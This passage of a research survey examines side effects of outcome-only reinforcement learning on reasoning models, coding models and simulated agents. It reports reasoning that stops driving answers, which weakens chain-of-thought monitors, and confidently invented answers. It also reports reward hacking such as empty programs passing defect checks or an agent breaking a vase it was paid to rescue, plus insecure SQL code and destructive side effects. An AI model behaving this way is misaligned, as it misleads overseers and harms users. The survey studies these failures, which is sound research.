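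One study trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, matrix operations and logic. The starting model could follow instructions but had had no reinforcement learning on reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Each measure held or improved on the remaining tasks. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

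Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where the gain was smaller, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. Reasoning that was already clear before training tended to stay clear. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out concrete slopes and line equations that a reader could check. On a matrix task, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to vague plans that restated the instructions.

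Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, and tested this by training copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the copies that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. The loss is concentrated on tasks where written reasoning did little to improve accuracy. It doesn't affect a user who only wants the right answer, but a user who reads the chain to check the answer is relying on an explanation that had little influence on it.

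The remedies allow a controlled comparison because they start from the same model and change only the training. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero. They first trained the model on a few worked explanations written by a stronger model, with the final answers left out, and then applied ordinary outcome-only training. The values are approximate and taken at the end of training.

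| Worked explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | Mostly higher than with none |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50–63% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 50–63% |

Without explanations, causal importance on these tasks fell only from about 0.1 to 0.05, and sufficiency from 0.2 to below 0.1. Both started near the minimum, so most of the gap between the first and last rows reflects reasoning that the outcome reward failed to build, and only a small part reflects reasoning it destroyed.

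A second remedy, which needs no expert examples, is to add either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, with the same weight as correctness. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and the gains remained. The extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model was almost always wrong at the start.

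Dependence on the reasoning fell more sharply in image models. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a picture, write a chain of thought and then rate the picture's technical quality. The reward depended on the output's format and on how well the ratings agreed with people's. To test whether the ratings depended on the chains, the researchers replaced each chain with one written for a different picture. The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and people's on one set of distorted images.

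| Model | With its own reasoning | With another picture's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7 billion, rewarded for correct ranking | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 billion, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32 billion, rewarded for accurate scores | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, a wrong description overrode what was in the picture. After training, the smaller models rated the picture almost regardless of the text, which makes them better judges of images but makes their explanations a poor guide to their ratings. The explanations had still improved. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model received the reasoning of the model rewarded for accurate scores, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Replacing the reasoning with filler text made little difference to any of the models, trained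 or not, so even the untrained ones did not need a description as long as they weren't given a false one.

A model that doesn't base its answer on its written reasoning can base it on almost anything that happens to predict the reward. In another test, the team added a neutral sentence to each prompt. The sentence appeared eight times for most of the good pictures and once for most of the bad ones. The trained model had a correlation of 0.89 when this pattern held and 0.59 when the team reversed it. A model trained with the number of repetitions shuffled had a correlation of about 0.82 in both cases.

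### Monitorability during training

Developers increasingly use a second AI model, called a monitor, to read chains of thought and look for misbehavior. This depends on monitorability, or how well a reader can detect from the reasoning what drove the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitorability can fail because the chain omits relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. A chain can be monitorable without recording the whole computation. If a model leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

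In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can detect from the chain of thought whether the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of affected cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears. Catching 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no unaffected cases.

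In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked this score through 800 steps of outcome-only training in two small models that had already learned to write long chains of thought. They trained separate copies on different data, so this is one of the few studies with both a dose-response curve and a comparison between training recipes. The instruction-following tasks reward a model for meeting stated constraints on its answer.

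| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Average monitorability initially rose with every kind of training data, although the reward did not include it. It then levelled off with science data and declined with math data, but kept rising with mixed data. These averages cover both models and three test areas, and some individual results fell. When the larger model trained on science alone, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and considerably on code.

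The split at step 300 exaggerates the contrast a little. Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain at the best point in the first 300 steps, and the later change from that same point. A reading that was high by chance would therefore inflate the early gain and lower the later change. Still, such a small error would not explain why math and mixed data behaved so differently after the same start.

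The rise in monitorability has less to do with honest reasoning than the term suggests. Better task performance did not consistently make models easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues link the early gains mainly to falling entropy, as the models' responses became narrower and more predictable, and to more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Monitorability can therefore rise in the same run in which the reasoning's causal importance falls, and the narrowing that reduces a chatbot's variety may make a reasoning model easier to monitor.

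They also found that monitorability can recover late in training. Models trained for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, and then for 600 more on instruction following alone, reached peaks of 0.64 and 0.57. Without the second stage, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.42. The two-stage models trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data.

### Monitorability at the largest developers

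These are small models, and developers of the largest ones optimize the objective much further. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) examined two of the company's frontier training runs with 13 evaluations. Monitorability rose in the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially degrade monitorability, but called the runs "only two datapoints" and warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

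One test did show a drop late in a frontier training run, in how well a monitor could detect deliberate underperformance. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI traced the drop to how they had chosen which problems to count. They sampled the model on each problem 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without it, and kept the problems on which the intervention seemed to increase underperformance. Late in the run the model had almost stopped responding to the intervention. When an intervention does nothing, chance still makes it look effective on about half of the problems, and on those there is nothing for a monitor to detect.

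Their corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem counts and the rest to score it. From about step 600, too few problems qualified for them to report a score. The apparent fall was therefore an artifact, but the test could no longer measure monitorability late in the run, so the correction doesn't show that it held. Other tests had low scores but no evidence of decline. For instance, OpenAI found very low monitorability on a test of whether a chain of thought reveals sycophancy.

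But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical document released with the model called this a "substantial decrease" and reported lower scores at most response lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The direction of the change is credible because OpenAI was reporting an unwelcome result about its own product.

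The cause is much less clear. A comparison between two finished models can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from everything else that changed. OpenAI says it changed both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Some safety experts told Fortune they worried less about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies copying it and taking it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning. Finding out whether the reward was responsible would require OpenAI to publish monitorability scores for copies of Astra saved during training, as it did for the two earlier runs.

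Astra's other safety results were better than Sol's. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. However, if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, less informative reasoning could account for some of the difference.

OpenAI's December evaluations found that models that think longer are easier to monitor, and that a smaller model thinking longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, though it uses more computing. Training can also target monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training signal that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, without using any particular monitor. The signal restored monitorability and sometimes raised it above its starting level. So far the evidence comes from models that researchers built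 for controlled experiments, and nobody has shown that this method works on monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger systems.

### Saying "I don't know"

The standard reward gives a model a reason to guess. If a correct answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The group comparison in DeepSeek's method strengthens this incentive. If 15 of 16 responses get no reward and one guess happens to be correct, that guess gets a push of +3.9, while the responses that declined to answer get −0.26, the same as the wrong ones.

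*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on math problems that have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard outcome-only training could cut the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. If that is a relative fall, a model that declined 50 of every 100 before training would decline fewer than 10 afterward, and would confidently make up answers to most of the others.

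The loss of appropriate refusal is among the clearest losses in outcome-only training, because Shi and colleagues reversed much of it by changing the training. They made unanswerable problems 10% of the training material, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of math and to factual questions. The test problems were synthetic, however, and how many invented answers users see in practice depends on how often real questions lack an answer.

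Other researchers change the reward instead of the questions. Suppose "I don't know" earns a reward of r, between the 0 for a wrong answer and the 1 for a right one. A model that maximizes its reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds r. With r = 0.3, it should answer if it has a 40% chance and decline if it has a 20% chance. A high r makes it decline many questions that it would have got right. The scheme also depends on calibration, since an overconfident model will answer questions it should decline.

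Experiments fit this reasoning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So performance drops somewhat, and it seems to drop more in small models.

*REIN* (2026) addresses questions for which every response in a group is wrong. The responses all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the usual comparison within the group. *REIN* treats such a question as beyond what the model knows and encourages it to abstain. This boundary is only an estimate, because the model might answer the question correctly in another group of responses or later in training.

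An abstention can also be unhelpful. If someone asks when a train will arrive but gives only its departure time, a reply that the speed and distance are missing helps more than a bare refusal. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for declining unanswerable questions, correctly naming what was missing, and answering the other questions correctly. The trained model handled unanswerable questions substantially better than its base model, was competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on them, and still performed well on answerable ones.

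## Coding models rewarded and judged by tests

Unit tests, a common outcome-only reward for coding models, check whether a program gives the right output. They rarely check how secure the program is or how easy it will be to change later.

### One model, three rewards

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, isolated the effect of the reward by changing it while keeping the rest of the training setup the same. They used an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in sizes of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained copies of each size with different rewards. One reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. Another was 1 if program analysis, which inspects code without running it, found no defects, and 0 otherwise. A hybrid reward was a weighted average of the two.

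The team measured different defects for different tasks. For two sets of security tasks, it built a detector for 18 known types of weakness. One set, SafeSQL, consists of programs that query a database. If such a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, an attacker can type in a command of their own, which is known as SQL injection. A safe program passes the text separately, so the database treats it only as data. With ordinary inputs, both kinds of program return the same rows and pass the same tests. For APPS+, a set of general programming problems, the team measured maintainability with a standard tool called MyPy, which looked for faults such as missing or inconsistent labels on the types of data a function handles.

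The table gives the results for the largest model as percentages of test tasks.

| Tasks | Reward | Passed all tests | No defects found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ (security) | Before training | 30 | 39 | 11 |
| | Tests only | 78 | 35 | 29 |
| | Program analysis only | 34 | 84 | 29 |
| | Hybrid | 76 | 83 | 62 |
| SafeSQL (security) | Before training | 65 | 88 | 59 |
| | Tests only | 87 | 6 | 4 |
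| | Program analysis only | 64 | 100 | 64 |
| | Hybrid | 86 | 100 | 86 |
| APPS+ (maintainability) | Before training | 59 | 16 | 11 |
| | Tests only | 67 | 15 | 12 |
| | Program analysis only | 56 | 94 | 54 |
| | Hybrid | 67 | 92 | 62 |

On the database tasks, training on tests alone made more programs work, but the number without a detected weakness fell from 75 of 85 to 5. This is a severe degradation, because almost no programs were still safe and far fewer were both working and safe than before training.

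Security fell under the tests-only reward in all six comparisons. On SafeSQL, it fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8% in the two smaller models. On SecCodePLT+, the smallest model lost 22 points, while the other two lost 5 and 4, which could be chance with 164 test tasks. Maintainability barely changed in the two larger models and fell from 22% to 17% in the smallest. It had little room to fall because most programs already had defects before training.

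Yao and colleagues do not explain why the database programs became unsafe. The shared-resource argument of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doesn't obviously apply, because a safe query takes hardly any more work than an unsafe one. Perhaps the unsafe style is slightly easier to get right. Reinforcement learning could then turn a small difference in how often the two styles pass the tests into a near-certain choice of the unsafe one, much as preference tuning amplifies a mild majority preference. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models. The experiment also compares models only before and after training, so it can't show whether security fell steadily or all at once.

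Rewarding only clean code had the opposite problem. The share of working programs fell in eight of nine comparisons, though often by little. The worst drop was from 20% to 4%, for the smallest model on APPS+. In early runs on another dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no defects to find. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward designed to prevent this. It discourages large changes in a program's length, because "empty code would always be 'safe'", and gives a high security score only if the program keeps the structure of a reference version.

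The hybrid reward avoided most of the damage. With it, the two larger models produced working programs at most 3 points less often than with the tests-only reward. On SecCodePLT+, the smallest model produced them 15 points less often, but its programs were both working and secure on 40% of tasks, compared with 9% with the tests-only reward.

The gains from the hybrid reward are less certain than the losses from the tests-only reward. Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the hybrid reward, so a model could have learned to satisfy them without writing code that was safer in other ways. This objection doesn't apply to the tests-only models' loss of security, because those models never trained against the detectors. The security detector errs toward flagging code as unsafe, so the true share of safe programs may be higher than 6%, but it was equally strict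 before training.

### METR's review by maintainers

Developers also use tests to judge finished models. SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the model's fix. In 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined how many of these fixes the projects' maintainers would accept.

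Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR asked them to accept each one or request revisions, as in their normal work, but to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any. METR counted fixes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. In a sample of 27 problems, it found only one where a valid fix had failed those tests.

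Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so a rejection does not always mean the code is bad. To measure this, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's fixes pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems and maintainers accept 24, the corrected acceptance rate is 24% ÷ 0.68, or 35%. The gap from the test score is then 25 points instead of 36.

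METR's figures are close to this example. Acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score with the correction and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the correction, maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

The correction is based on only 47 human changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. By a rough calculation, the corrected gap could then be as small as 16 points or as large as 30. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

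Maintainers rejected changes for different reasons. Some of the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is a loss in an omitted quality. Other changes broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. Tests are meant to catch those failures, so part of the gap between passing tests and being accepted comes from weak tests. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted few additional changes because many of the additional passing ones had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

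METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their changes after reviewers comment. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The gap is a shortfall but does not prove degradation, because the maintainers did not review changes that the same models made before their developers trained them on tests. The models might also not have known each project's conventions.

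There is also no good evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but this difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### Code that agents extend themselves

A fix that a maintainer would accept today may still make the next one harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making coding agents build on their own earlier work. The benchmark has 36 problems, split into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. In later steps it must add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. At each step the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation.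 It never sees the tests that grade it.

Orlanski and colleagues track two properties of the code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in overly complicated functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each extra branch raises it. Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 3, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. Each small function has a mass of 12 and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200 ÷ 320, or about 0.63. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

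Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps as the agent kept adding near-identical branches. Almost all of the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

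Human-written code also degrades, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 past changes from each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step or sampled change | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The 53% shows that erosion often rises even without AI. The comparison of speeds is less exact than the others, because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human change may be a one-line fix. The agents also wrote small programs from scratch, where one bloated function can dominate the score, whereas many of the human projects are large and mature.

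Asking the agent for better code raised the code's quality but mostly did not slow its decline. One set of instructions listed habits for the agent to avoid, such as needless checks and over-engineering.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

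With these instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project, so much of the shortfall reflects the models' default behavior rather than the limits of their ability. But quality still tended to decline from step to step, at about the same rate as before, and only GPT-5.4 ended a problem with cleaner code than it started with. GPT-5.5 also solved fewer steps.

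The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the curves show only the decay that occurs as an agent keeps extending a program. Measuring the effect of continued optimization by a developer would require a different test, such as running the benchmark on one model's training checkpoints.

It is also unclear how much the decay matters in practice. A program's erosion barely correlated with whether the agent passed the next step (−0.02) and correlated only weakly with what that step cost (0.17). Lines of code predicted cost much better (0.50). Erosion may matter more to people who have to read the code, but Orlanski and colleagues did not test that.

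Newer models have improved on verbosity more clearly than on erosion. On Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 0.16 at very high reasoning effort, slightly below the human average of 0.19. Its erosion was 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the older GPT-5.5. At medium effort, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had an erosion of 0.70, more than twice the human average.

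### Thirteen current models

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models on correctness, maintainability, security and efficiency. Few earlier studies measured any quality beyond the one they targeted. Kadam left out SWE-bench Verified because the leading system had reached 97% on it, and instead tested capability on programming contest problems from after July 1, 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. Each model answered without special instructions about quality.

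| Measure | Correlation with success on the contest problems |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Maintainability score from an AI judge | 0.90 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| Programs that work and are secure (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Server programs that work and resist attacks (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Efficiency, from the number of processor instructions | 0.22 |
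| Efficiency, from running time (Mercury) | 0.15 |

Stronger models wrote cleaner and safer code, but not faster code. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 70% of the contest problems, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 22%. Opus 5.5 had 21 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and gpt-oss-120b had 29, but their efficiency scores were almost the same, at 78 and 79.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Kadam, who works at Cerby, the software company that funded the experiments. Kadam plans to release the code and outputs, which would let others check the figures. Some of the correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. CWEval and BaxBench give no credit to a program that fails its ordinary tests, so a model that writes more working programs will tend to score higher even if those programs are no safer. The count of security issues avoids this problem because Kadam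 applied it to every program. Three of the thirteen models were also far weaker than the rest, and a few outliers can produce a high correlation on their own.

Kadam reports that agents that solve more software tasks also produce less eroded code on SlopCodeBench, with a correlation of −0.97. This is hard to reconcile with Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, where GPT-6.1 Sol has an erosion of 0.70 and GLM-5.3 has 0.56, although GPT-6.1 Sol solved more of Kadam's software tasks. The leaderboard ran the two models with different software and effort settings, which may explain the difference.

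If Kadam's main result holds, models that pass more tests write safer code, whereas training on tests alone made Yao and colleagues' models write less safe code. Both can be true because Yao and colleagues changed only the reward, while commercial models differ in size, training data, methods and rewards. A developer that wants to sell a coding model also has reasons to work on security directly. If developers used something like the hybrid reward, their best models would score well on both tests and security, and a comparison across models would look like Kadam's. Success on contest problems measures how capable a model is, not how hard its developer optimized for tests alone.

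Kadam's comparison is therefore good evidence that higher test scores do not have to come with less secure code, but it doesn't show that a tests-only reward is safe. A better score also doesn't mean that the problem has gone away. On SusVibes, a benchmark of larger coding tasks, the ten strongest models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

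Kadam also trained two versions of Google's open Gemma 4 model, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, on a combined reward modelled on that of Yao and colleagues. With four attempts per task, the trained models' code had 14 and 13 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines. The untrained models' code had 21 and 19 when Kadam kept the best of four attempts. But on measures that the reward did not use, such as code complexity and the share of programs that both worked and were secure, the trained models were mostly no better than the untrained ones. This supports the suspicion that some of the gain from a hybrid reward is specific to the tool that supplies the reward. Kadam did not train any model on tests alone, so the experiment doesn't repeat the comparison that showed the loss of security.

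The result on efficiency is harder to explain. Ordinary tests give little or no credit for speed, but they give none for security or maintainability either, so that omission can't be the only reason speed didn't improve. Developers may have put more work into security and maintainability. Stronger models can write fast code when speed is the task. On two benchmarks that ask agents to make existing software faster, results rose almost in step with general coding ability (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98).

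## Side effects of reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds and robots

Rewards for reaching a place or moving an object, like rewards for passing tests, ignore whatever else the agent changes along the way. Researchers call such a change a side effect if the task did not require it and the reward did not count it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), breaking a vase on the shortest path across a room is a side effect because the agent could have walked around the vase, while breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the task requires it.

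### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a vase is broken after a robot crosses a room. The robot or a cat may have knocked it over. To find out what the robot did, an evaluator compares the room's final state with the inaction baseline, which is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing.

A simpler baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent for everything that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties based on the starting state in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the agent must reach a goal square. An agent trained with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. Under two of the three penalties that used the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

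Using inaction as a training baseline can also cause problems. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it off the end. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the penalty counted the intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break.

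Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures with a stepwise baseline, which compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline can still miss harm. If a car would crash whenever its driver did nothing, spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison.

These distortions arise because the agent trains on the comparison. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) therefore recommends the inaction baseline for scoring finished agents in simulations but warns against training on that score.

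### The box in the corner

The best-known small test comes from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tiny grid worlds, each with a reward that the agent sees and a true score that it doesn't. In one, a box blocks the direct way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The true score also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, where nobody can move it again, and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

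The agent starts directly above a box. If it steps down, it pushes the box into a corner and reaches the goal in four more steps. It can also walk around the box in two steps, push it to the right with a third, and reach the goal in another four. The box can then still be pushed back to where it started. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a total of five steps for the first route and seven for the second.

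| Behavior | Steps | Reward the agent sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Walk around and push it sideways | 7 | 43 | 43 |
| Never reach the goal or move the box | 100 | −100 | −100 |

The route that pushes the box into a corner gains 2 points of reward but incurs a 10-point penalty that counts only in the true score. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned high rewards but did not account for whether the box could be moved back. Even the corner route has a far higher true score than never reaching the goal, so the damage does not make the agent worse than useless.

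A designer could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state. Suppose, for illustration, that the corner push cuts off 60% of states, the sideways push cuts off 10%, and each penalty applies once. The corner route then earns 45 − 0.6β and the detour earns 43 − 0.1β, so the detour earns more when β exceeds 4.

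A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the exact baseline state. The agent can't do this after either push, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Both routes then receive the full penalty, and the corner route scores higher at any β.

Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues supported this reasoning. On a scale where the corner route scores 0 and the detour scores 1, agents scored 0 with no penalty and 0 with the cruder measure. With relative reachability they scored close to 1 but lost 2 points out of 45. The researchers chose the penalty's weight, β, by checking which value gave the best true score. A designer who could see the true score would not need a side-effect penalty, so the result shows that the penalty can work with a well-chosen weight, but not how easily a designer would find that weight.

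### SafeLife

SafeLife is a larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward, often lie in or near its path. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

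The world changes even if the agent does nothing, so Wainwright and Eckersley compared averages over many states instead of single final states. They recorded the 1,000 states after the agent's run, and the 1,000 states after a copy of the level had run without the agent for the same length of time. They averaged each set, then calculated how much green pattern someone would have to move, add or remove to turn one average into the other.

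Agents trained with the PPO algorithm on the task reward alone caused 30% to 50% fewer side effects early in training, as they learned to focus on their goals. After that, they became better and faster at the task but no safer. They were less destructive than they had been as beginners, but they still did far more damage than an absent agent, which would score zero. Further optimization did not increase the damage at any stage of training.

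Wainwright and Eckersley blame the remaining damage mainly on the reward and partly on mistakes. In one kind of level, for example, it is much easier to walk through a fragile green pattern than a yellow one that would repair itself.

They also tried a penalty of λ points for every cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows the results on levels without spawners. Performance and damage are shares of their largest possible values.

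| Penalty λ | Building: performance | Building: damage | Removing: performance | Removing: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

At λ = 1, the builders did 40% less damage and completed about 12% less of their task. Raising λ to 1.5 cut damage by 63%, but performance fell by almost half.

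On levels with spawners, the penalty could do harm. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level of chance variation, to 0.91. The penalty gave the agents a reason to destroy whatever kept changing the board, the same failure as taking the sushi off the belt. When agents only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

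### Attainable utility preservation

A better penalty would ignore changes that the agent can easily undo. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to do this by penalizing actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. With one such goal, the agent trains on

task reward − λ × |attainable score after the action − attainable score after doing nothing|

If destroying a green cell lowers the attainable score on the other goal from 10 to 7, an agent with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 loses 0.3 points. The penalty is larger for wedging a crate in a corner than for moving it somewhere the agent can move it back from.

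Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with only one goal besides the task, which had no particular meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. A second network then spent a million steps learning how high the agent could push that number from any position. Finally, the agent trained on its real task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

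| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Removing, easier levels | About 75% | About the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues' penalty for side effects reduced damage on all four tasks and lowered the reward on only one. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect agents but need not be true of agents still learning. They suspect the penalty acts as a useful hint during training, because agents learned faster once it applied.

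On levels where nothing moved by itself, the simple starting-state penalty usually prevented at least as much damage as AUP, but agents trained with it earned less reward. On levels with spawners, agents trained with the penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and most experiments used only eight. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, although every AUP setting still caused less damage than PPO. AUP is also sensitive to the weight of its penalty, λ. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. AUP limits side effects only in the trained agent, so the agent can still cause damage during training.

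### Safety Gym

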